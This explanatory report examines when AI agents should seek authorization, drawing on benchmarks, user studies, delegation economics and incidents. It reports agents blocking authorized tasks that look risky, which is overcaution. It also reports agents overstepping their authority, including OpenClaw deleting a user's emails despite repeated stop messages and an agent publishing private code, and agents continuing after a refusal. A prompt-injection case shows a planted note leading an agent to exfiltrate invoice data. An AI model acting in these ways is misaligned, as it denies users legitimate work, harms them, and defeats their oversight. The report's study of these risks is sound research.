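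More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5.4-nano wrongly held 80.4% of authorized actions with reasoning off and 44.6% with reasoning set high, but the rate for Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 16.1% at its lowest setting to 33.9% at high.

In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out tasks instead of judging descriptions. They built 1,000 sets of four tasks that share tools and a workflow but vary in whether the task looks risky and whether the agent has permission. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the unauthorized tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the authorized tasks that looked risky. An "uncensored" version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B completed 90.2% of the risky-looking authorized tasks, against 37.1% for the standard version, but blocked only 66.4% of the unauthorized ones, against 97.4%. The tradeoff between the two errors isn't fixed, though, since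 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, blocked as many unauthorized tasks as GPT-5.5 and completed twice as many of the authorized ones.

An agent can fail to complete a task through incompetence, so these figures overstate needless caution. The unauthorized tasks were also disguised versions of harmful requests, which a model may recognize as harmful without considering permission.

Claude Opus 4.8 took part in all three tests. The errors below are errors by each test's own answer key.

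| Test | What the model did | Acted when it should have held back | Held back or failed when it should have acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pochampally | Judged everyday actions | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| Serdar and Mertayak | Judged actions modelled on incidents | 2% | 20% to 23.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Carried out tasks with tools | 0.1% | 59.6% |

The model rarely went ahead when the evidence contained an obvious warning, such as a finding that the action was unlawful. It often went ahead when the only issue was whether the user would have liked to be asked. The office agent's $400 database cancellation is one of these everyday actions, because nothing on the invoice looks wrong. Even if a developer correctly reports that its model almost never takes an unsafe action, the manager may learn little about her case.

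### With the rule written out

Pochampally gave three of the models cases in which the right decision followed from a written policy. Their accuracy, averaged over the cases where they should act and those where they should ask, was between 97.3% and 100%. The few errors were all needless questions, prompted by details such as a legal hold that the policy did not make relevant. GPT-5.6 Luna had acted in 41.5% of the cases where the students would have held back, yet it made no mistakes when given a policy. Models of this quality can evidently follow a rule, but they differ in the test they apply when they aren't given one.

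People agree more under a written policy too. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked three security experts whether a stated policy permitted an operation in each of 200 situations. All three agreed on 186. Pochampally's students were unanimous on about half of their cases, though they had four answers to choose from and the experts had two.

Smaller models are less dependable even when given a written policy. Jing and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of 448 requests that access policies forbade, while the larger Qwen3.5-27B approved one.

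### A rule, a standard and 61 judges

Lawyers have compared a model with human judges under both a rule and a standard. When a dispute crosses state lines, an American court must first decide which state's law applies. Under the traditional rule, courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened. Under the standard that many states adopted later, they apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Critics predicted that the standard would let judges make biased decisions, especially in favour of plaintiffs, according to Lutzi's (2023) summary of the debate.

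Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a fictional but realistic car accident case. They varied whether the court sat in Wyoming, which keeps the rule, or in South Dakota, which uses the standard. They also varied the states of the accident and the parties' shared home, and which side was more sympathetic. They found only weak evidence that the law influenced the judges' decisions.

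Eric Posner and Shivam Saran ran such experiments on language models. *Judge AI* (2025) tested GPT-4o on a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had already decided. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. *Silicon Formalism* tested GPT-5 on the car accident case. GPT-5 followed the law every time, under both the rule and the standard. Judges given the same case followed the law more often under the rule, as most lawyers would expect, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they made mistakes even under the rule.

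The car accident had an answer that lawyers could check, so this is weaker support than it seems for Casey and Niblett's prediction that readily available machine judgment will remove the choice between rules and standards. Courts have applied the "most significant relationship" test for decades, and when two people from one state collide in another, it usually points to the state where they both live. By Kaplow's later definition, the test is close to a rule for such a case, because earlier decisions have already supplied its content. An agent judging what a particular office manager would consider significant has no such decisions to rely on.

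The judges and GPT-5 also had all the relevant facts in the file, but the office agent has to find out for itself that the database holds customer records.

Posner doesn't see the model's consistency as entirely good. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which he noted that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. He added that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. So a manager who asks her agent why it thought the cancellation was minor, then rewrites her instructions based on the answer, may be fixing the wrong problem.

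### The same answer, or the expected one

"Predictable" can mean that a model gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question. Models vary widely in this: across the ten that Pochampally tested, the share of scenarios in which a model gave the same answer all five times ranged from 52.6% to 93.6%. In Serdar and Mertayak's test, DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning off reached the right majority verdict in 93.4% of scenarios, the best of any combination of model and reasoning setting, but it was right in all five trials in only 79.2%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at its minimal setting had a slightly lower majority score but was right in all five trials in 91.5% of scenarios. An office that renews the same plan every month may prefer Gemini, because it would be less likely to ask for approval one month and go ahead without asking the next.

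"Predictable" can also mean that the model gives the answer its principal expected, which consistency does not guarantee. All 30 combinations held the credit-limit increase, which would have surprised a bank that had signed off on every check. The office manager can read her $500 cap, but a model's habits aren't written down, so she learns them by watching what it does. Serdar and Mertayak also caution that their scores describe dated versions of each model and may not hold after a provider's update. She would then have to learn the model's habits again.

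Even a perfectly consistent model that shared the majority's view would surprise many principals. Pochampally's students split two to one on 70 of the 149 scenarios that had a majority, so a model that always gave the majority answer would have surprised one of the three students in nearly half of them. To do better, the model would need to know which student it was working for.

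## Does asking the user protect the user?

An agent that cannot tell what its user would want can always ask her. Spending caps, flags and tests of significance determine only when the agent asks, so they rely on the user to judge each request. If she approves every request, it makes little difference where the threshold is set.

### When is a question worth asking?

Suppose an agent could either ask before an action or go ahead. Let q be the chance that an attentive user would refuse the action, H the harm if it wrongly goes ahead, and c the cost of interrupting her. Real users miss things, so let r be the share of bad actions that the user actually catches when asked. A question prevents harm only when the action is bad and she catches it, so on average it saves r × q × H. The agent should ask when

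r × q × H > c

Suppose an attentive manager would refuse 3% of the actions, a bad action costs $1,000, and answering each question takes $2 worth of her time.

| Share of bad actions she catches | Harm prevented per question | Smallest harm that justifies a $2 question |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (fully attentive) | $30.00 | $67 |
| 13.6% | $4.08 | $490 |
| 5% | $1.50 | $1,333 |

At a 5% catch rate, the question costs more than it saves. The last column works as a spending cap. If 3% of payments are bad and a bad payment loses the whole amount, an attentive manager should set her cap at $67 and an inattentive one at $1,333. The inattentive manager needs more protection, but questions don't provide it, so it has to come from something else.

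The formula omits one drawback of asking, which is that a user sometimes refuses good actions by mistake. It also treats r as fixed, although each question may make the user less careful with the next.

### How much do users catch?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, and reject the other 3%, the same figure as in the example. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. We can't infer q from the rejection rate either, because users may miss bad actions that they would reject if they paid attention, and some of their rejections may have nothing to do with danger.

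To measure r, someone has to plant a bad action and see who notices. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic reviewer that Anthropic offers as a replacement for these prompts blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and would have allowed six that testers refused.

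Anthropic was defending its own product, and the setting was artificial. The testers were not working on their own code, so they risked nothing by approving, and many people are surely more careful with their own files. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which would tend to make them more careful than usual. The programmer Simon Willison accepted on his blog that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the reviewer still missed 11% of the commands.

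Researchers outside Anthropic have also found scrutiny declining. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects, across 11,429 reviews. The reviewers approved 30.1% of submissions in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. They also left 22% fewer comments by the end. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient with everyone. Yu and colleagues think habit explains the pattern best, but they could not measure the quality of the agents' code. If it improved, some of the extra approvals were deserved.

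A user can also pay attention and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents at work. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although how often they found defects varied a lot. Similarly, if an agent asks the office manager "Cancel the $400 database plan?", she may think it over carefully and still say yes, because the question doesn't mention customer records.

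A company could copy the vendor's method to measure how often its own users catch an agent's errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether the user catches them. A manager who learns that she approved three of four payments planted as errors may reasonably decide that the agent should refuse such payments instead of asking her.

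### Users who wrote their own rules

So far the users have been answering questions that someone else chose. Yan's preregistered user study tested whether people do better when they set the permissions themselves. Yan analysed data from 113 American adults who did not work in software, each of whom supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day. The assistant took 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them: calling the airport, buying $12 travel insurance and a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, posting publicly about the trip, and reading the user's bank transactions and private messages.

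One group approved or denied each action. In the second group, an automatic reviewer let eight actions through and referred ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the tasks. The third group began by writing a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action.

| | Asked every time | Automatic reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
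| Questions per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Out-of-task actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Out-of-task actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After adjustment, the blocking rate among people with their own rules was 20.1 percentage points lower than among those whom the assistant asked every time, and 14.5 points lower than among those with the automatic reviewer. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

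Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask" rules, which left the decision to the people who wrote them. Under these rules, the rule-writers were asked about 199 out-of-task actions and approved 133. "Allow" rules let through only 15 such actions, and "never" rules blocked 31.

Yan randomly assigned the first participants to groups but later recruited more people for the rule-writing group alone, and those added participants could have differed from the rest. Excluding them widened the gaps to 25.0 and 19.0 points but left only 16 rule-writers.

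Approving an action in this study wasn't necessarily a mistake. Yan counted an action as overreach if the day's tasks didn't require it, and someone offered travel insurance for $12 may be glad to have it. All 31 rule-writers who were asked about calling the airport approved. But in 56 cases, the assistant asked to take a kind of action that the participant had earlier said it should never take, and in 24 of those the participant approved. These participants may have had good reasons to change their minds, or the action may have seemed more reasonable once an assistant proposed it.

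Fatigue doesn't easily explain the result, since the rule-writers each answered about seven fewer questions than the people the assistant asked every time. Some of the gap in approvals arose because "never" rules had already removed actions that the rule-writers would have refused. Yet the rule-writers blocked fewer actions in total, even counting those blocked by "never" rules. Yan's data can't show why, but one guess is that people who have written "ask me first" feel they have already been careful. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

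### A rule that says "ask" postpones the decision

An "ask" rule leaves the user to decide each case by her own standard, such as "do I mind this?", usually while she is busy with something else. A user who chooses "ask" because it seems like a cautious middle option is choosing a standard that she must apply herself.

"Ask" may still be the right choice, because someone writing a rule for a whole category has little idea which actions it will cover. In Yan's study, every action that read private information was out of task, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked them all without stopping any necessary work. Only ten of the 35 rule-writers chose "never", while 23 chose "ask", but they had no way of knowing in advance that the task would need none of these actions.

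Over-inclusive triggers make matters worse because they use up the attention that important questions need. Suppose a narrow rule produces ten questions in a session, each about an action with a 3% chance of being bad and $1,000 at stake. At the 17% catch rate that Anthropic found early in a session, the questions prevent $51 of harm for $20 of the user's time. Now suppose a broader rule adds 60 questions about harmless actions before those ten. If the catch rate has fallen to 5% by the time the user reaches the original ten, they prevent only $15 of harm, and all 70 questions cost $140 of the user's time.

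Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this effect with 125 proposed actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately hard to judge. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a floor of 20%. When the reviewer received every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer received only 64% of the actions, chosen by risk score. Turan notes that this pattern follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so the simulation can't be evidence that they do. Anthropic's testers did get worse as their sessions went on, but they started at 17%, far below the perfect reliability assumed in the simulation.

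An attacker can also exploit a tired reviewer. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hides one malicious action among 50 routine ones. If the system sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the reviewer approves the malicious one 40% of the time. If it sends 26%, the reviewer is still fresh and catches the malicious action. This suggests that a company that tells its agents to ask about everything is easier to attack.

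### Fewer questions

Asking users less often has proved difficult in practice. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that they tended either to prompt users frequently or to rely on automatic review that users could barely inspect or control. In ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, users had to approve every action that a permission setting covered, and the researchers found no way to approve an action in advance.

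Users of agents other than Claude Code also turn off permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that 80 involved users who had let the agent do everything without prompts, because they would otherwise have faced hundreds per session.

An agent confined to a sandbox, where it can't do much damage, can take most actions without asking permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability. In the formula, a sandbox lowers H until asking is no longer worthwhile.

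Another way is to time the checks better. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy et al., 2025) presents a model that spaces out checks during a long task, weighing the time each check takes against the time the user would lose by finding an error late and redoing the work. In a study of 48 participants, it cut task completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 participants preferred it. The model counts errors as lost time, so it is better suited to mistakes that people can fix by redoing the work, such as a wrongly filled spreadsheet, than to ones they can't undo, such as a sent email.

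### Better-described requests

In 31 of the 290 file reports, the prompts lacked information that users needed. They showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits every command in the script.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much a better description helps. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. A malicious note in a supplier's document leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine unless the user knows where the contents came from.

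Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious, through one of four interfaces.

| What the request showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
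| The same facts, arranged to state the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last step is the least certain, because after adjustment the difference between showing the log and stating the consequence could have been zero. The study was small, and Hossain and colleagues had not preregistered the analysis. Stating the consequence also didn't help with violations that depended on several earlier steps, where people approved seven of 30 bad requests with either interface.

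A better description raises both r and c. If the cost of a question rises with reading time, stating the consequence raises the cost of a $2 question with a short description to about $4. At the study's catch rates, and with the same 3% and $1,000 as before, the net saving per question still rises from $11.50 to about $18.70. But the catch rates would probably fall in an office. Even with a short description, these volunteers caught 45% of bad requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. They made only 12 decisions, and half the requests were bad, so they had good reason to look for trouble. Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation becomes the main risk when violations are rare.

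Still, the office manager would probably answer differently if the agent asked, "Cancel the database plan? This erases 4,000 customer records." To write that question, the agent has to know about the records, and learning about them is the hardest part of judging whether the cancellation is significant.

### Approving the plan

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that approving actions one by one is "already showing strain" and lists reviewing plans before execution as one alternative.

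A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes the agent's goal in the terms the user used to give the instruction. The user also sees it before the agent starts, when refusing is easy. A manager who reads "I will cancel the four subscriptions that nobody used this year and move our records to a cheaper vendor" can object to the change of vendor before any records have moved.

The 39% doesn't show that plan review catches dangerous actions. People also reject plans because they prefer another approach or because the agent misunderstood them, and Anthropic doesn't report why its users did. No study described here has tested whether people notice a dangerous step planted in a plan. And a plan covers only what the agent foresaw. If the agent discovers at the third step that the cheaper vendor won't accept the records, it either asks again or relies on inferred authority for whatever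 it does next.

### Refusing as a rule

The principal could instead have the software refuse some actions without asking her. A ban doesn't depend on her attention, but it also stops good actions. If blocking a good action costs G, a ban does better than letting everything through when q × H is greater than (1 − q) × G. With the same 3% and $1,000, this holds when G is less than about $31. In Yan's study, the "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the tasks required, along with the 31 that the tasks didn't require.

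A principal can keep G low by doing the rare legitimate action herself. Anthropic classes some actions, such as sending a company's code or secrets to an external destination, as "hard denies", which the automatic reviewer is designed never to approve. A user who wants to do one of these things has to leave the automatic mode or run the command herself. That takes a minute or two, which is a burden if she does it daily but little trouble if she does it once a year. She also can't approve by reflex, because there is no button to click.

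Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, which go ahead unless the user cancels in time. Because not responding counts as permission, the countdown protects an inattentive user only if she can still undo the action when she notices it.

Asking also protects the user only if the agent respects a refusal. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several permission requests, watched the agent continue with another approach, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary. If an agent treats a refusal as an objection only to the method, the user may refuse a harmful action and still suffer the same harm from another one.

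## How much discretion does each design leave to the agent?

An agent's discretion depends on both the wording of the test for seeking authorization and who or what applies it. The test may be applied by program code, the agent itself, a second model such as a permission classifier, or a person. For example, "Ask before spending more than $500" is worded as a rule. In a payment system it works as one, because a program compares the amount with $500. If it appears only in the agent's instructions, the agent decides what counts as spending, whether the rule covers the current step, and whether to comply.

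Many developers instruct an agent to ask for authorization but build nothing to enforce the instruction. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that an agent may be told to "ask before sending" when nothing checks the message before it goes out. Bucci and Lu call confusing a stated policy with an enforced one a common source of failure. According to *Before the Tool Call* (2026), the decision to run a tool call currently rests either with the model, through its training, or with whatever checks the application's developers wrote, and neither is secure enough.

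Even when code does the checking, it may check something less specific than the written rule. The big cloud companies let an administrator choose which kinds of tool an agent can use. This can establish that the agent may make payments, but not that a particular payment serves the user's task. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited three toolkits for building agents, including one from the payments company Stripe, to see whether they check the actual values in each call before running it. He argues that common default settings treat access to a tool as permission to use it. If nothing checks the amount, an agent with a payment tool can pay any sum, whatever limit its instructions contain.

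If the test for seeking permission is vague, a permission classifier moves the discretion from the agent to the classifier without making the test clearer. When a person applies the test, the agent keeps some discretion because it chooses when to ask and how to word the question. Pochampally found that a plain "yes" settled simple permission questions 97.5% of the time but was far less reliable for questions that asked about more than permission. The agent also has discretion in interpreting answers to these broader questions.

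### The same cap in two places

The office manager could put her $500 cap in the agent's instructions or have the payment system enforce it, and her choice would change what happens with the four subscriptions.

| Action | Cap in the agent's instructions | Cap in the payment system |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel an unused $15 plan | Goes ahead | Goes ahead, since there is no payment to check |
| Renew last year's plan for $600 | Asks, if it remembers the cap and treats the year as one purchase | Blocks a single $600 charge, allows twelve of $50 |
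| Cancel the $400 database plan | Goes ahead, unless it notices the customer records and asks anyway | Goes ahead, since there is no payment to check |
| Sign a three-year, $30,000 contract | Asks, if it counts signing as spending | Doesn't see the signature, blocks the first monthly bill of $833 |

The payment system leaves the agent no discretion over charges above $500. The limit holds even if the agent forgets it or concludes that the manager would approve the charge. But the system checks only payments, so if the agent signs a contract, the company already owes the money by the time the system blocks the first bill.

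An agent that applies the cap itself may read "spending" broadly enough to include the signature, and it may ask about the database for reasons the cap doesn't cover. Each "if" and "unless" in the middle column marks a point where the agent has discretion. Some of that discretion helps the manager, but she can't tell beforehand which parts will.

### An inbox and a lost instruction

The safety researcher in Yan's example was Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence effort (Fortune, 2026). In February 2026 she set OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her own computer, to work on her real inbox. Her instruction, in posts that Willison (2026) reproduced, was to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to." OpenClaw had handled a test inbox well for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec,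 deletes emails without permission*.

Yue says the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses a conversation that has outgrown the text a model can take in at once, and that her instruction was lost in the process. The agent started deleting messages, and a screenshot shows it planning to bin everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of messages to keep. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm she sent four messages, starting with a question about what it was doing and ending with "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept going, and she had to run to the computer because she couldn't stop it from her phone.

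The instruction to do nothing without approval was a clear rule. It had no borderline cases and didn't require the agent to judge which actions were significant, so on paper the agent had no discretion. But the rule was only a sentence in the model's working memory, and in practice the agent could do anything the mail account allowed. Yue herself attributes the failure to compaction, but even if she is wrong about the cause, the instruction was the only safeguard. If the agent had held a credential that could read mail but not delete it, it could not have deleted her mail even after losing the instruction.

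Yue's attempts to stop the agent had the same weakness, because they were more sentences for the model to read. Tom's Hardware reports that commenters told her OpenClaw's code recognises a plain "stop". None of her four messages was that single word. So a rule applied by code did exist, but such rules usually work only when their terms are met exactly, and hers didn't meet them.

Bucci and Lu recommend that a system decline to act whenever it can't verify that it has authority. An instruction kept in a conversation has the opposite default, because once the text is gone, only the agent's credentials limit what it can do. Limits can also be lost when one agent passes work to another. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for multi-agent systems, gives an example in which the task's goal survives every handoff while the user's limit weakens, disappears and is finally broken.

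### The economics of delegation

Economists have studied how much discretion a principal should give an agent who knows more than she does and wants something slightly different. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018) traces the theory to Bengt Holmström's 1977 doctoral thesis, which weighed the gain from letting an agent choose freely against the risk that it pursues its own objectives. The principal in these models can't pay the agent for good choices. She can only restrict its options, which *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) describes as committing to a set of decisions from which the agent picks its favourite.

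In the standard example, the right amount to spend on a task is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for $1,000. The agent knows the right amount and the manager doesn't, but the agent always prefers to spend b more than that. The manager's loss is the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

If the agent chooses freely, it overspends by b every time, and the loss is b². If the manager fixes one amount for every task, the best she can do is 0.5, and the expected loss is 1/12, or 0.083. Now suppose she sets a cap at c. Whenever the right amount is below c − b, the agent gets its way and overspends by b. Otherwise it spends exactly c. The expected loss is

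b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³] / 3

which is smallest when c = 1 − b. With b = 0.2, the manager should set the cap at 0.8, or $800. It constrains the agent in the 40% of tasks whose right amount is above $600. The average right amount for those tasks is $800, so the cap is also the best single figure for them.

| Agent's bias, b | Best cap | Loss with free choice | Loss with the best cap | Loss with one fixed amount |
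|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.160 | 0.075 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

When the bias b is 0.2, an agent with no limit causes less than half the loss of a fixed amount, because its knowledge helps more than its bias hurts. Adding the cap removes only about a quarter of the remaining loss, since the agent still overspends by $200 in the 60% of tasks where it stays under the cap. The cap should fall as the bias grows, until at 0.5 the agent spends the same amount every time and has no discretion. A low cap therefore makes sense for an agent whose preferences are far from its principal's, but it mostly gets in the way of one that nearly shares them.

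The cap in this model is an absolute limit, whereas the office manager's cap requires the agent to ask her before spending more. Whether asking helps depends on what she can check. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) work with a related classic model, due to Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in which the informed party only sends a message and the other party decides. An agent that wants too much will exaggerate, and a sensible manager will discount what it tells her. With b = 0.2, the agent can credibly tell her only whether the right amount is above or below $100. She then approves $550 or $50, and her expected loss is 0.061, which is worse than if she let the agent do as it likes. She would do far better if she could see the invoice, so "ask me first" restores control only to the extent that she can verify the answer.

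### What the cap takes for granted

Setting only a cap makes sense if the manager knows that the agent leans toward overspending. An agent keen to finish the job may well overspend, but some of the models that Yang and colleagues tested failed to complete most of the authorized tasks that merely looked risky, and a cap would not correct that. If the manager knows the size of the bias but not its direction, she can allow any amount from $200 to $800. Only one limit then constrains the agent, the upper if it leans high or the lower if it leans low, and the expected loss is 0.029 either way. A minimum spend would be odd for an office agent, but the nearest equivalent for permissions is a list of actions that the agent should take without asking.

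The principal may not know how biased the agent is either. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* concludes that a principal who is sufficiently averse to large errors should still give every agent the same cap, while one who is less averse to them may do better by offering a choice of terms.

The best limit also depends on which situations arise. Alonso and Matouschek (2007), in *Relational delegation*, find that when the agent's bias is small, letting it do anything below a threshold is best for any smooth distribution of circumstances. An example in Jia (2026), *Random Cap*, shows that a threshold may not be best when circumstances are lumpy. In an office version of that example, a department needs either a small plan that should cost $400 or a large one that should cost $900, and the agent always wants to spend $100 extra. Any cap high enough for the large plan lets the agent spend $500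 on the small one. If the manager permits only $400 and $900, the agent picks $400 when the need is small, because that is closer to the $500 it wants. The manager then gets the right amount for both plans, which no cap can achieve.

Jia's main result is that a manager who knows the average need but nothing else about how needs vary is safest drawing the cap at random and revealing it before the agent chooses. No single cap is safe against every pattern of needs. Jia concedes that literal lotteries over legal caps are uncommon, and an office manager would also have trouble explaining one to her finance department.

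For AI agents, the simple theory's most important assumption is that everything at stake lies on one measurable scale. Cancelling the database would lose customer records, and no dollar amount captures that harm. The theory can also fail when an agent makes two decisions at once, even if both are about money. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) shows that the principal sometimes does better to fix the total and let the agent divide it than to cap each decision separately. Suppose the agent buys software for two departments and wants to overspend by 0.4 on each. The total loss is 0.149 under separate caps but 0.083 under a fixed joint budget of 1, because an agent that wants too much for both departments equally has no reason to distort the split. If the agent wants to overspend by only 0.2 on each, separate caps are better, with a loss of 0.059.

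The theory also assumes that the agent knows the right answer but wants something else. An office agent may not know that the database holds customer records, in which case its knowledge is no reason to delegate to it.

### Discretion inside a rule

An enforced rule still leaves the agent some choices that the rule's author may not have noticed. In *The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) define the gap as the difference between what a principal means to authorize and what the agent ends up doing. They attribute it to instructions that leave things out, outside content that the agent mistakes for its principal's wishes, and limits that break up as work passes between stages. When instructions omit a condition, the agent fills it in itself. Their position paper explains how the gap arises but doesn't measure how often it does.

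Their example is a traveller, Alice, who asks for an economy flight from New York to Boston tomorrow morning for under $250. The instruction leaves open whether the limit applies to the listed fare or the final charge, and whether the agent should stop and ask if the cheapest flight is slightly over, even though the number makes it look like a rule. If no flight qualifies, an agent may decide that the time was flexible and book an afternoon flight.

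How an action is classified can matter more than the limit set for its class. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) present the AuthorizationBench experiments that Pochampally cites in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent treats posting on the forum as part of consulting it, and publishes sensitive code from the user's account. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem with refunds. A program can check whether the amount is within the agent's limit, but not whether the refund is the kind that needs a manager's approval or the customer's consent.

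An agent, or a system of agents, also decides where one action ends and the next begins. In Alice's case, a planning agent picks an 8:00 flight, which meets her time condition. A ranking agent chooses an economy ticket listed at $235, which meets her class and price conditions. The booking service then adds $28 in taxes and seat fees, and checks only that a seat is available and that the payment went through. Alice pays $263, which is over her limit. Each step met the conditions it checked, but none checked the finished booking against all of them. The splitters described earlier deliberately made payments smaller to stay under a threshold, whereas here the division of labour bypassed the limit without anyone intending it.

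A rule also leaves the agent to choose among the actions it permits. Suppose the office has twelve subscriptions, and the agent may keep, cancel or downgrade each one without any step exceeding the $500 cap. The rule then permits 531,441 possible outcomes, including cancelling everything. A limit on each step constrains the overall result very little when there are many steps.

Some actions bypass permission rules. Course slides from UT Austin give the example of a program that changes students' grades by calling the grading system directly. The program's calls are not tool calls, so permission rules don't apply to them, and the operating system can't check whether a grade is correct. If the program runs on a schedule, there is also nobody present to ask.

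Microsoft's *PAuth* tries to reduce this discretion by authorizing operations as specific as "transfer $100 to Bob", whereas existing systems grant a general power to transfer money. The user's request counts as permission only for the operations needed to carry it out faithfully, and each online service receives a precise description of the calls it should expect. This would have stopped the forum post if the description left out posting. Something still has to derive the description from the user's words, so "get our software subscriptions under control" would need as much interpreting as before, but the interpretation would be finished before the agent acted.

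### Should an agent judge the reach of its own authority?

The case for leaving significance open is that most limits are unwritten. Someone who hires a bookkeeper doesn't list everything a bookkeeper shouldn't do, and a human delegate who is unsure can work out what the principal would object to, ask her, or decline. The forum user shouldn't have needed a rule against publishing his code. The office manager also shouldn't have to predict which of her plans holds customer records if an agent that opens the account and finds 4,000 of them can work out that she would want to know.

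The argument against a standard is that the agent judges the significance of its own actions. Under the major questions doctrine, a court decides whether an agency's plan is major, but an AI agent told to ask before anything significant makes that decision itself. If it classes a database cancellation as routine tidying, it authorizes itself to cancel, and if it classes a credit-limit increase as serious, it can hold up work that its principal has already approved. The agent's classifications therefore determine how far its authority goes, and the principal's instruction determines much less than she thinks.

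The discretion a standard leaves to the agent is more worrying if the agent's misjudgments lean in one direction. A manager can tolerate scattered errors. But if the agent tends to see its next step as minor because that step would finish the job, then under an open-ended standard this tendency will affect its decisions most in cases that no rule covers.

Zhang and colleagues provide some of the best evidence. Their tasks leave the unauthorized action technically possible, so only the agent's restraint prevents it, and a simulated user answers questions but never volunteers information. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. They did so in 17.9% of runs where the action would do direct harm and 20.8% where it wouldn't, which suggests that the prospect of harm did little to restrain them. They overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5%) than under planted instructions (17.6%),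 which fits a tendency to favor getting things done. Setting the models to reason harder made almost no difference overall (19.1% against 19.3%).

These rates come from situations modelled on real cases of overreach, so everyday rates are probably lower. They also leave out needless stalling.

In the same experiment, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. A standing instruction to consult might not produce the same one-third reduction, because these agents chose when to consult. Those that did may have been more careful to begin with, or may have faced tasks where the limit was easier to see. Pochampally also found that models ask less when acting than when judging, which suggests that agents are least willing to consult when it would be most useful.

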